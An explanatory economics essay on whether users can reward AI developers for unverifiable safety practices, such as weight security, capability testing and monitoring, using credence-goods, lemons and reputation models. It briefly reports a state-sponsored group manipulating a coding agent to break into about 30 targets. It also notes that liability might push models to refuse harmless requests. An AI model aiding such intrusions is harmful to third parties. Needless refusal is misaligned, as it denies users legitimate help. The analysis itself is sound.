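# Can consumers reward or punish AI developers for safety practices they cannot verify?

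## What can users see of a developer's safety work?

An AI developer's safety practices are the things it does to make its systems less harmful, such as testing a model before release, protecting it from theft, monitoring how customers use it, employing people for this work, and sometimes delaying a release that looks too risky. Consumer pressure here means the influence users have on these practices when they favour developers they believe to be careful and avoid those they believe to be careless. People often cite it as a reason developers would invest in safety even without a law requiring it. The idea comes from ordinary markets, where a restaurant that serves bad food loses its diners. Diners can taste the food, but AI users can observe much less of a developer's safety practices, a difference economists have terms for.

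### Search, experience and credence qualities

Economists classify a product's properties by when, if ever, the buyer can judge them. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which the buyer can determine by inspection before paying, from experience qualities, which she learns only by using the product. His *Advertising as Information* (1974) gives the style of a dress as an example of the first and the taste of canned tuna as an example of the second. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence qualities, which the buyer cannot readily judge even after using the product.

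Economists have since applied the word "credence" to two different situations, as *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) explains. In the first, the buyer does not know what he needs. A driver can tell after a repair that his car runs, but not whether the mechanic replaced more parts than necessary, and *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) observes that this worry remains after the repair is done and the bill has arrived. In the second, the buyer knows what she wants but cannot find out whether she got it, because it concerns how the product was made. The 2011 paper mentions tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods. The tuna has an experience quality, its taste, and a credence quality, how it was caught. A developer's safety practices resemble the fishing method in that they are part of how the product is made.

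A buyer's power over the seller depends on the type of quality. With a search quality, she can walk away before paying. With an experience quality, Nelson wrote, her main control is whether she buys the brand again. Neither helps with a credence quality. A reviewer on Jotwell (2010), a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, used cameras to illustrate this. Customers who notice that Kodak has made its cameras worse will return them and complain online, and that threat is enough to deter the company. But if a manufacturer gives up the green production methods for which customers pay extra, the camera may work exactly as before, and the manufacturer keeps the premium.

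A chatbot has properties of every kind:

| Property | Kind of quality | How a user could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Search | By reading the price list |
| Speed | Search, given a free trial | By sending a few messages |
| Usefulness | Experience | By working with it for some weeks |
| Error rate | Partly experience, partly credence | By catching mistakes, which takes knowledge of the subject |
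| Security of model weights | Credence | Only if a theft becomes public |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Credence | Only from what the developer or an outsider reports |
| Internal monitoring | Credence | Only from reports, leaks or a visible failure |

A developer could neglect weight security, dangerous-capability testing and internal monitoring and still sell a fast, cheap and useful chatbot. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Dangerous-capability testing checks, before release, whether a model could help someone do things like build a weapon or break into a computer network. Internal monitoring means watching for misuse by customers and for unwanted actions by the developer's own models.

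A developer can also describe its safety practices in its advertising, accurately or not. Nelson worked out when buyers may trust claims about things they cannot inspect. The fear of losing repeat customers keeps a seller truthful if the claim brings no extra profit from first sales, or if the seller could make it true at no cost. By this test, buyers may trust the claim that Pepto-Bismol is a remedy for upset stomachs, but not that it is the most soothing one, since the makers of the least soothing remedy would have the same reason to say so. "We test our models thoroughly" also seems to me to fail the test, because it may attract customers and costs money to make true. Buyers have even less reason to trust it, because using a model does not show them how thoroughly it was tested, while someone who takes a stomach remedy at least finds out how her stomach feels.

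### Safe answers and safe conduct

Much of what people mean by a chatbot's safety is the safety of its answers, such as whether it gives a wrong drug dose or encourages someone in a delusion. Users can see part of this because they read the answers, but they are unlikely to see rare failures. Suppose a chatbot gives a seriously harmful answer in one conversation out of 100,000. Someone who has 1,000 conversations with it in a year has about a 1 per cent chance of getting such an answer. If a billion people each had one conversation a week, about 10,000 of them would get one every week. The developer has access to the records, so it might be able to see a pattern that a single user could not.

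Using a model reveals almost nothing about how safely its developer acts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave some examples in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its first public sale of shares. The company had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026). A customer who used Claude every day during the delay could not have detected it from the answers. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic also wrote that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that someone might circumvent its monitoring systems or disable them by accident. Honest customers would not notice such a failure, because their answers would stay the same.

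It also matters who is harmed. Personal harm falls on the user who chose the product. A man who falls ill because a chatbot gave him the wrong dose for a medicine has a reason to stop using it, and if he traces his illness to the chatbot, he knows to do so. Diffuse harm spreads over many people, most of whom did not choose the product. According to NDTV Profit's account of the prospectus, in September 2025 Anthropic detected what it called a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into roughly 30 targets around the world. A limited number of the intrusions succeeded. Such a break-in can hurt anyone who has data with the target or relies on its services, and these people had no part in choosing Claude. The attacks would not have worsened an ordinary programmer's experience of the tool.

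Unsafe answers often harm the individual user, while careless conduct often spreads harm across the public, but there are exceptions. Anthropic warned investors that hackers could access both information about its models and users' personal data, according to the CBS News article *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Weak security therefore puts the customer at risk along with everyone else. A purely self-interested customer would pay only to protect her own data, so her choices could support only part of the security the public needs.

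### From practice to investment

Users' choices can raise a developer's spending on safety only if several things happen in sequence. Suppose a developer cuts its monitoring staff. Some sign of the cut has to reach the public, such as a leak, a lower score from an outside rater, or an accident. Users have to see it, understand it and think worse of the company. Enough of them have to care enough to switch to a more expensive or less familiar product. The developer then has to lose enough money for the loss to stand out from normal monthly variation. Finally, its managers have to connect the loss with the cut and hire the staff back, even though a publicity campaign might recover the customers for less.

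Every step in the same chain has to work before a careful developer can earn a reward. Losses compound, so if each of the five steps passed on half of the effect, about 3 per cent would remain at the end. If no signal reaches buyers, they cannot pay careful developers more than careless ones, a situation economists call a market for lemons.

Buyers may also see a signal about safety and blame the wrong companies. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI (the most capable systems, whoever builds them) could damage the entire industry's reputation, in a passage quoted by Boston 25 News in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Careful companies would then lose customers along with the careless one, which would do little to reward care. Pressure on the company at fault would be more useful, and Anthropic also warned that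 a failure to manage safety risks could hurt its own brand and business, as NDTV Profit reported. I think that warning is weak evidence of how customers behave, because companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling list of risks, as Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News.

### Who can withdraw what

The people and firms at the "choice" step differ greatly in how much revenue they can withdraw from a developer. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, earns its income from advertising, consumer subscriptions, products for organisations, and usage fees from companies whose software sends requests to its models through a programming interface. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports more than 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users at the end of August and advertising revenue of $1 billion a year, which is a dollar or slightly less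 per user. When a free user leaves, OpenAI loses no fee, but it does lose the attention that advertisers pay for and whatever it might have learned from her conversations.

A user's attention may become worth more. The Information reported in *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* that the number of advertisers on ChatGPT rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000. Advertisers are also customers, and they could stop buying ads if being associated with ChatGPT embarrassed them.

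Subscribers can stop paying, but only a small minority of users subscribe. About 100 million customers pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, according to press reports on an investor presentation, summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

Businesses that pay by use can withhold far more money, and they provide most of Anthropic's revenue, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that about 11,900 customers each brought the company at least $100,000 over twelve months, and about 250 of them at least $10 million. The five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Adding the third-quarter figure in PYMNTS to the half-year figure in the prospectus gives revenue of about $33 billion for that period, so these five spent roughly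 $1.7 billion each on average. That average is more than ChatGPT's advertising would bring in over a year at its August rate. A business that pays by use can also withdraw only part of its spending, by sending some of its requests to another developer's model without closing its account. Anthropic told investors that large customers might reduce or stop their spending.

Dissatisfied customers can leave a company, or they can complain, privately or publicly, to try to change what it does. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit costs the developer money but doesn't show why the customer left. A cancelled subscription looks the same whether the customer objected to poor safety testing, found a cheaper rival or no longer needed the product. Voice supplies the reason, but managers can ignore it if nobody seems ready to leave.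 Hirschman also noticed that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, though they would have complained most effectively. If that happens with safety, a careless developer is left with the customers who don't mind poor safety practices.

Free users probably have more influence by complaining publicly than by leaving, because their complaints can reach subscribers and business customers who have money to withdraw. People who suffer diffuse harm from a product they have never used can't leave it, but they can still complain.

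### An early statement of the problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, writing at OpenAI, set out much of this difficulty in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The paper names three typical sources of companies' incentives to make products safe: market forces, liability law, and regulation by government or industry. In the standard theory, market forces work because consumers have accurate information about a product's safety, either before its release or from the harm it does afterwards. Consumers refuse unsafe products or pay less for them, and the company's reputation suffers too. If markets functioned well and both companies and consumers had perfect information about expected harm, companies would invest the socially optimal amount in safety.

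Askell and colleagues doubt market forces in AI first because consumers lack information about safety. Consumers cannot directly evaluate the safety of aviation software, they wrote, and have the same trouble with complex machine learning models, especially since neural networks' decisions are notoriously hard to explain. A consumer who cannot assess the risk cannot adjust what she is willing to pay. She could track failures after release, but she and the public would be exposed in the meantime, and some failures may be irreversible. The developer may not know how safe its product is either. Safety is hard to measure even for people who understand the technical details, so an overconfident company can invest too little in it without deceiving anybody. This differs from the tuna case, where the fishing company knows what nets it used.

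They also worried about harm to outsiders, which better information would not solve. They expected AI companies to under-invest in preventing harm to people who are not their customers. Cars pose a similar risk. In 2018, Volkswagen recalled over 8,000 vehicles for a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. They also noted that careful development takes more time and money, puts tighter constraints on the product, and sometimes lowers performance. Users may well notice slower releases and reduced performance even when they cannot see the care behind them.

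This argument rests on the economics of product safety, without data on how AI users behave. Askell and colleagues also deliberately chose a pessimistic case, in which companies gain at least moderately from being first and care only about profit. They did not find the second assumption plausible. They asked why pharmaceutical companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that market forces, along with regulation, self-regulation and liability, had made established industries bear more of the cost of their own failures.

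## What happens when buyers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones?

Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (an American word for bad cars) that the ignorance Askell and colleagues worried about can damage a whole market. In the extreme case, nobody trades, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

### Akerlof's used cars

To put Akerlof's example in dollars, suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $20,000 to their owners, with values spread evenly across that range. Buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does, so if they could judge quality, every car could sell at a price that suited both sides. But only the owners know which cars are good, so all cars sell at the same price. If that price is $10,000, owners who value their cars at more than that keep them. The cars still on offer are worth an average of $5,000 to their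 owners and $7,500 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and the average car is then worth about $5,600 to a buyer. The same thing happens at any price, because the average car on offer is worth only three-quarters of the price to a buyer.

Akerlof also noticed that sellers in such a market have a reason to offer poor quality, because the return on good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group. Suppose there are ten equally popular AI developers, and users pay according to how careful they think developers are on average. One developer spends $4 per user on precautions worth $10 to each user. The average rises by $1, so all ten developers can charge $1 more, including the nine that spent nothing. The careful developer loses $3 per user.

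The market for chatbots would not disappear as the used-car market does in Akerlof's model, because users can still judge price, speed and usefulness. Developers would keep competing on the things users notice, but would stop spending on safety practices users cannot verify.

### Quality that the seller chooses

In Akerlof's example, the quality of each car is already fixed when the owner decides whether to sell, but a developer can cut its spending on safety practices after customers have signed up. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that one party can act at another's expense without being observed. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) applies the term to companies that sell access to language models, because their customers cannot check whether they report usage honestly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies another example, in which a provider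 secretly answers with a cheaper model than the one the customer is paying for. Customers typically see only the answers, so they have difficulty detecting the switch, and a cut in internal monitoring would be even harder for them to detect.

Car buyers eventually find out what they bought, and two of the remedies Akerlof discussed depend on that. A guarantee helps a buyer who notices a fault, and a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future. His third remedy, licensing, can work even if the buyer never learns how good the product is, because somebody else checks the seller.

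Even buyers who get feedback may learn little from it. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of AI systems in which 330 people each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could rely on their own judgement or pick one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones, or lemons, 15 per cent. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Participants earned money for right answers and found out after every decision whether the answer was right. Yet people who knew nothing about the individual systems misjudged how common lemons were, and their estimates did not improve significantly with practice. They used the AI systems too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common.

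Another set of participants saw a label with each system's test accuracy. Although a third of the lemons also scored well, the label helped people get about one more answer in ten right when the pool held three lemons. With nine lemons, the improvement was small and not statistically significant. Learning was harder in the experiment than in real life because the pool changed after every decision, so nobody could stay with a system that had worked well. But it was also much easier in another way, because chatbot users never get quick, truthful feedback on a developer's safety practices.

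### Two developers and an informed minority

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models competition between sellers who choose the quality of their product when that quality is hidden from buyers. Quality here means reliability, such as fewer errors and invented facts. The reasoning applies to safety practices only to the extent that those practices benefit the user.

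Two firms decide in three stages. First, each firm chooses a careful or a careless technology. The careful one costs more to develop and run, and it makes the product slower. Next, a careful firm decides how much effort to put into certification. Certification usually means a statement by an outside body that a developer or system meets a stated standard, but the paper also counts other truthful evidence, such as audited reports. Finally, both firms set prices. Each firm looks ahead when it chooses its technology, so the model is solved backwards, starting with prices.

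Only some users can make use of a certificate. The informed share, written λ, is the fraction of buyers who can understand truthful safety information and act on it. All users notice that the careful product is slower. On average, they therefore think it better than the careless one by

Δ = λv − ℓ

where v is what the extra reliability is worth to a user and ℓ is what the slowness costs her. If nobody understands the certificate, the careful product just looks slow.

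Users also prefer one firm or the other for reasons that have nothing to do with care, such as a familiar interface. The model spreads them evenly along a line with a firm at each end, and a user dislikes a product more the further away it is. When the other firm is careless, the careful firm's profit is

(3t + Δ − c)²/(18t) − F − kx²/2

The paper has no numerical example, so the values below are made up.

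| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| t | How strongly users prefer the nearer firm | 1 |
| v | Value of the extra reliability to a user | 1.5 |
| ℓ | Cost of the slowness to a user | 0.2 |
| c | Extra cost of serving each user carefully | 0.3 |
| F | Fixed cost of the careful technology | Varies |
| x | Certification effort | 0 |
| k | How steeply the cost of certification rises | Irrelevant while x is 0 |

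The first part of the formula is the firm's margin per user, (3t + Δ − c)/3, multiplied by its share of users, (3t + Δ − c)/(6t). Δ appears in both because a firm that users think is better can charge more and attract more users. If both firms are careless, each charges 1 above its basic costs and serves half of the users, for a profit of 0.5. A firm will choose care only if it can earn more than 0.5 by doing so.

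| Informed share λ | Perceived advantage Δ | Careful firm's share of users | Its profit before fixed costs | Care pays if F is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 67% | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 54% | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 1/3 | 0.3 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 47% | 0.44 | Never pays |

When everyone is informed, the careful firm earns 0.39 more than it would by staying careless, before it pays the fixed cost. This gain is its safety premium, the extra profit a developer earns because buyers believe it is careful. When only a fifth of users are informed, a careful firm would earn about 0.44 in total, less than by staying careless, even if the careful technology cost nothing to develop, so the firm stays careless. The break-even share is one third (0.5 divided by 1.5), where λv, the average benefit users perceive, just covers the slowness and the extra running cost.

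The break-even share of informed users does not depend on t, so making it easier to switch between developers would not make care profitable if too few users were informed. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that easier substitution may not give firms more reason to be reliable.

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, describe the long-standing "informed minority" hypothesis in law and economics, that a minority of buyers who pay attention to contract terms can keep sellers in line for everyone. Schwartz and Wilde, in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*, had earlier pointed out that real markets lie between perfect information and perfect ignorance, and that lawmakers need to work out where. The share of informed buyers is one way to describe a market's position. But the share needed to make firms careful could be more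 than half. It is one third when the extra reliability is worth 1.5 to each user, but would be two-thirds if it were worth 0.75. And when only one firm becomes careful, an uninformed user benefits only if she happens to choose that firm.

### The quality trap

Suppose a fifth of users are informed and the careful technology has a fixed cost of 0.2. If one firm adopted it, users would gain 0.46 in total, mainly because the careful firm's customers would pay only about 0.23 more for extra reliability worth 1.5 to each of them. The careless rival would gain 0.07 because price competition would ease. The careful firm would lose 0.26, so neither firm has a reason to adopt the technology first, even though users and the two firms together would gain 0.27.

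Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. The only stable outcome is for both firms to be careless, although total welfare would be higher if one firm were careful. In the example, when a fifth of users are informed, the trap occurs at any fixed cost up to about 0.47.

The example suggests that users' limited understanding, which the paper gives as the cause of the trap, is only part of the cause. Informing every user would shrink the trap but not remove it. One careful firm would then be worth having at any fixed cost up to about 0.64, but being careful would be profitable only up to 0.39. The careful firm cannot charge users the full value of its care because its rival responds by cutting its own price.

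Developers may also invest too little in safety when they sell to businesses. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its AI in their customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Tsoy assumes the agencies know how much safety training the developer has done. A safer AI saves them money, so the developer can charge them more for access, but each agency bargains over the fee and keeps part of the saving. The agencies might be willing to pay jointly for more safety work, but because they negotiate separately, the developer may do too little of it.

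The agencies can also do safety training, and competition generally pushes them to do more of it than would maximize the industry's total profit. Tsoy's model may describe Anthropic's situation better than a model of individual users does, since businesses bring in most of the company's revenue. But it covers everyday errors, not catastrophic risks.

### Why the remedies are not interchangeable

Zhang and colleagues compare three remedies for the trap, and each acts on a different part of the firm's decision.

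Certification can encourage care only by raising the share of users who are informed. With a fixed cost of 0.2, about 70 per cent of users in the example would have to be informed before a firm chose care. The firm also has to pay for the certification. Suppose that 20 per cent of users are initially informed, that each unit of effort adds 50 percentage points, and that k is 0.5. The firm's most profitable effort raises the informed share to about 47 per cent, well above the one-third threshold. But certification costs the firm 0.07, so it earns slightly less than the 0.5 it would earn by being careless. If a standard reporting format halved k, the firm would certify more and inform about 82 per cent of users. Care would then be more profitable than carelessness, but only if the fixed cost were no more than about 0.08.

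A minimum standard forbids the careless technology, so users do not need to understand anything. With a fixed cost of 0.2, making both firms careful would yield a total gain of 0.6, more than twice the gain from one careful firm. But both firms would have to pay the fixed cost, so the standard would do more harm than good if that cost exceeded 0.5. Neither firm could charge extra for safety, because its rival would be just as careful, and each firm's profit would fall from 0.5 to 0.3. Zhang and colleagues think standards suit uses such as medicine and safety-critical programming, where undetected errors can do great damage. For casual drafting or brainstorming, a standard might remove fast, cheap tools that people had good reason to use.

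Liability makes a firm pay for harm that care would have prevented. It also works when users understand nothing about safety. In the example, with a fifth of users informed and a fixed cost of 0.2, one firm would switch to care if staying careless added about 0.75 per user to its expected damages, which is half of what the extra reliability is worth to a user. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that too much liability could discourage useful products or lead models to refuse harmless requests, and that some harms are hard to trace to a provider. They suggest combining remedies, for instance by reducing liability for providers that pass an audit.

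Tsoy also finds that minimum safety levels and fines for accidents can both increase spending on safety without public money, but they reduce profits, and a very strict minimum could drive the developer out of the market. Subsidies increase both safety spending and profits, but taxpayers or the industry have to fund them. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which is a strong assumption for practices like internal monitoring because inspectors would have to be able to observe things that customers cannot.

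### How much the assumptions matter

The one-third threshold depends on a questionable assumption about users. Zhang and colleagues give every user the average perception of the careful product, as if each person understood a fifth of the certificate. It seems more realistic that a fifth of users understand it and the rest ignore it. When the example is solved again with these two groups, all the informed users choose the careful firm, and the careless firm stops competing for them and raises its price to everyone else. The careful firm can then raise its price too. It earns about 0.54 before fixed costs instead of 0.44, and the break-even share falls from one third to about one sixth.

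The trap shrinks by about a quarter but remains. With a fifth of users informed, care is now profitable up to a fixed cost of about 0.04, while one careful firm would be worth having up to about 0.39. The finding that the market provides too little care therefore seems more robust than any particular estimate of how many informed users the market needs.

The model also leaves out what users might infer from a missing certificate. If users assumed that any firm without a certificate was careless, even those who could not interpret one would put some pressure on firms to get certified. Zhang and colleagues excluded this possibility to focus on users who cannot understand truthful information.

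The firms in the model compete only once, so a careless firm does not risk losing customers later. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that reputations form slowly when users cannot diagnose errors, but they do not model repeated dealings between firms and users. They also assume that every certificate is truthful. If a careless firm could also obtain one, informed users could no longer tell which firm to reward.

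For safety practices, the most important limitation may be that v counts only benefits to the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Suppose care prevents harm worth 1.5 per user, but only 0.4 of that would have fallen on the user. The break-even share becomes 0.5 divided by 0.4, or 125 per cent, so a careful firm whose customers cared only about themselves would lose money even if every user understood the certificate.

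## Can reputation discipline safety work that nobody sees?

The two developers in Zhang and colleagues' model compete only once, so neither risks losing future sales. Real developers sell to the same customers month after month, and a company that customers trust can charge more for as long as the trust lasts. Economists have worked out when the fear of losing that extra income is strong enough to stop a seller from cheating.

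### How future profits keep a seller honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would make a firm deliver the quality it promised if no court enforced the promise. They assumed that managers care only about money, not honesty. They also made punishment easy by assuming that customers share information freely. If a firm sells one customer a poor product, all of them know by their next purchase and stop taking its word for anything they cannot check.

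Even under these conditions, firms cheat if competition has pushed the price of a good product down to what it costs to make. A firm that earns no profit on future sales has no reason to protect them, and it can gain once by selling a cheap product at the price of a good one. Customers foresee this and pay only for the minimum quality. A firm stays honest only if the price of the good product is far enough above its cost that future profits outweigh the one-time gain. Klein and Leffler found the idea in Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that goldsmiths earn more than equally skilled workers because customers trust them with precious metals.

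Money that a firm has spent and cannot recover, such as the cost of making its name famous, can also give it a reason to keep its promises, because it loses the benefit of that spending if customers leave. Klein and Leffler therefore treated heavy advertising as a sign that a firm will probably keep its promises, whatever the advertisements claim.

Carl Shapiro calculated the size of the extra profit in a working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), and an article, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). A firm with a good reputation can cut quality to the minimum, charge the old price until customers notice, and leave the market. To prevent this, the price has to exceed the cost by the interest rate times the saving from cutting quality. If a good product costs $10 more to make than the worst one allowed, and the interest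 rate is 5 per cent between one purchase and the next, the premium is 50 cents. New firms cannot earn this premium immediately, because they first have to sell good products at the price of poor ones. They lose $10 on each sale in the first period, and 50 cents a period afterwards is a fair return on that investment.

### How large the premium has to be

In Klein and Leffler's model, customers always find out when a firm cheats. Because an AI developer's customers may not, the calculation also needs a detection probability, the chance that buyers learn of careless practice in a given period.

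| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m | The safety premium per year, after the developer has paid for its precautions |
| s | What the developer saves in a year by being careless |
| δ | The discount factor, or what a dollar next year is worth today |
| q | The detection probability per year |

Suppose a careful developer considers dropping its precautions for a year. It saves s. With probability q, buyers find out, and the developer loses its premium from the next year onwards, for good. The lost premiums are worth

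δm + δ²m + δ³m + … = δm/(1 − δ)

today. Care pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

qδm/(1 − δ) ≥ s

Rearranging this gives the smallest premium that keeps the developer careful:

m ≥ s(1 − δ)/(δq)

The condition is the same for a developer that intends to stay careless until somebody notices, since it faces the same choice every year. With s = 1 and δ = 0.9, the premium needed is:

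| Detection probability q | Average wait until discovery | Premium needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 years | 11 |

When q is 0.5, a reputation premium of 0.22 a year is enough, because it is worth 2 today and an even chance of losing 2 just offsets a saving of 1. When q is 0.01, the premium has to be 11 a year, or 11 times what the developer would save by neglecting the safety work. Shapiro derived a formula of the same form for qualities that buyers sometimes miss, and he gave safety features as an example of a quality that is difficult to detect even after purchase.

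Customers may not be willing to pay a premium that large. In the example with two competing developers, when every user was informed and the careful technology had a fixed cost of 0.2, the careful developer earned 0.19 more than it would have by being careless. If it could drop its precautions without users noticing, it would save 0.4, which is the fixed cost plus the extra 0.3 it spends on each of its users, who make up two-thirds of the market. With δ = 0.9, it would stay careful only if the detection probability q were at least 24 per cent. If q were 1 per cent, it would need a premium of 4.4, but the extra reliability is worth only 1.5 to each user.

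The condition also depends on how long customers stay away. If they came back after one year, the premium needed at q = 0.5 would be 2.2 instead of 0.22.

Shapiro pointed out that a legal minimum for quality makes reputation work better. The higher the minimum, the less a firm can save by cutting quality while customers still trust it, so a smaller price premium is enough to deter it. He weighed this against the loss to customers who would have preferred a cheaper product below the minimum.

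### Rare failures, long delays and short horizons

Several features of AI development raise the required premium. One is that carelessness rarely has visible results. Suppose a developer with poor security has a 10 per cent chance of a serious theft in a given year, half of such thefts become public, and outsiders can trace a fifth of the public ones to neglect rather than bad luck. The chance that outsiders detect the neglect in that year is then 1 per cent.

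A clean record is nearly worthless as evidence of safety when careless developers are rarely exposed. Suppose a buyer thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that buyers never wrongly accuse a careful one. If a careless developer has a 50 per cent chance of being exposed each year, three years without a scandal make her about 89 per cent confident that the developer is careful. If the yearly chance is 1 per cent, ten years without a scandal raise her confidence to only about 52.5 per cent. New developers would need a very long time to earn a reputation for safety, and established ones may have a good reputation only because nothing has come to light.

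Delay in discovery has a similar effect. A thief who steals a model's weights may not use them openly for years. If buyers were certain to discover carelessness, but only after ten years, the premium needed would be 1.9 times the annual saving, compared with 0.11 times if they discovered it after one year. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982), Shapiro showed that reputation works only imperfectly because it rewards good quality after a lag. Sellers who choose quality once and for all choose a lower level than they would if buyers were fully informed.

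Reputation also works only when customers can learn from small failures. A bad meal does limited harm, and other diners can learn from it. If the first visible result of careless testing were an attack that shut down a country's hospitals, customers would learn about the developer's practices too late to prevent the damage. The commercial penalty also stops growing once the developer is ruined, so a developer that one disaster would ruin has no further financial reason to prevent a disaster ten times as large.

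Racing shortens the time a developer has to profit from a good reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes frontier AI companies as competing for market share in a race they regard as existential. A company that thinks it may lose its market to a rival within a few years should value future premiums less. If δ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the premium needed at q = 0.5 rises from 0.22 to 2. Racing may also raise s, since a company that skips a month of testing gains a month of sales. But δ could still be high for some of these companies, because a developer whose shareholders paid for profits many years away has a lot of future business to lose.

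A developer's decision depends on what its managers believe q to be. Trout lists overconfidence among the problems of a young industry with many venture-backed firms. Managers who are sure their model is safe will expect no scandal, so the threat of one won't change what they do.

### Who exposes careless practice

Outsiders and insiders can both make safety lapses more likely to be detected, but they see different things. Researchers can test a released model and publish what they find, for example that it gives instructions for making a weapon. They cannot test internal monitoring or the security of the model's weights from outside. Former staff may know that a test never took place, but saying so can hurt their job prospects or break a confidentiality agreement. Journalists can protect such sources and reach far more people, but they usually depend on someone inside the company to learn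 about internal matters.

Incident reports from developers or victims give buyers direct evidence of failures, but they can mislead buyers about which developers are careful. Anthropic could report the 2025 misuse of Claude Code because it had detected the misuse. A developer with no monitoring would have had nothing to report, and its record would have looked cleaner. If buyers punish every company that reports an incident, they give companies a reason to monitor less.

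Several weak sources of information can add up to a strong one. If only researchers are watching, with a 5 per cent chance of exposing a careless developer each year, the premium needed is 2.2. If journalists, former staff and incident reports also each have an independent 5 per cent chance, the total chance of exposure, q, rises to about 19 per cent and the premium needed falls to 0.6. Adding sources would help less if they all depended on the same insider.

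The news also has to reach customers. Klein and Leffler noted that cheating becomes more profitable when customers communicate imperfectly or forget, or when new customers arrive who haven't heard about it. All three conditions seem likely for a product that is still gaining users quickly. A large developer can hide less in one respect, because a customer's friends and family have probably used the same product and can compare their experiences with hers.

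### What customers learn by using a product

Reputation can work even when customers judge a product imperfectly after using it, as Rogerson (1983) showed in *Reputation and Product Quality*. In the model, better firms end up with more customers because fewer of theirs leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. But this requires quality to affect customers' satisfaction on average, and a developer's hidden safety practices seldom do.

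People may not learn even about the AI behaviour they can see. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) studied how well people predict what a chatbot would choose for them. Participants first made economic decisions involving risk, waiting for a larger payment, sharing with others, and strategic games. They then predicted what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would choose in the same problems if asked to decide on a person's behalf, and earned a bonus if their prediction was close to the model's average choice.

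In every problem, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. Individual participants also tended to expect the model to choose what they had chosen themselves. He et al. found no evidence that participants with more experience of generative AI predicted more accurately. This comparison is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not assign participants to use AI more or less. The study also concerned economic preferences, not dangerous behaviour. Still, a user who assumes that a model shares her values has little reason to look into how its developer tested it.

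Even when a reputation forms, it can reward the wrong thing. In *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, Erlei and Meub (2024) had participants play experts and customers in an online market. In the first of two experiments, 300 people traded for 25 rounds in groups of three experts and three customers. Two experts in each group diagnosed a customer's problem correctly half the time and the third three-quarters of the time, but customers could not see which expert was more accurate. After ten rounds, the experts could rent an algorithm that raised accuracy to as much as 90 per cent, with customers paying the small cost.

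In one experiment, the better experts were significantly less likely to rent an algorithm. Those who avoided it seem to have expected customers to take its use as a sign of low ability. In a second experiment, experts could not build a reputation once the algorithm was available, and the two types used it equally often. An AI developer could have a similar reason to avoid a useful precaution, such as inviting outsiders to look for faults, if customers took it as a sign that the model was dangerous.

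### Reputation against other remedies

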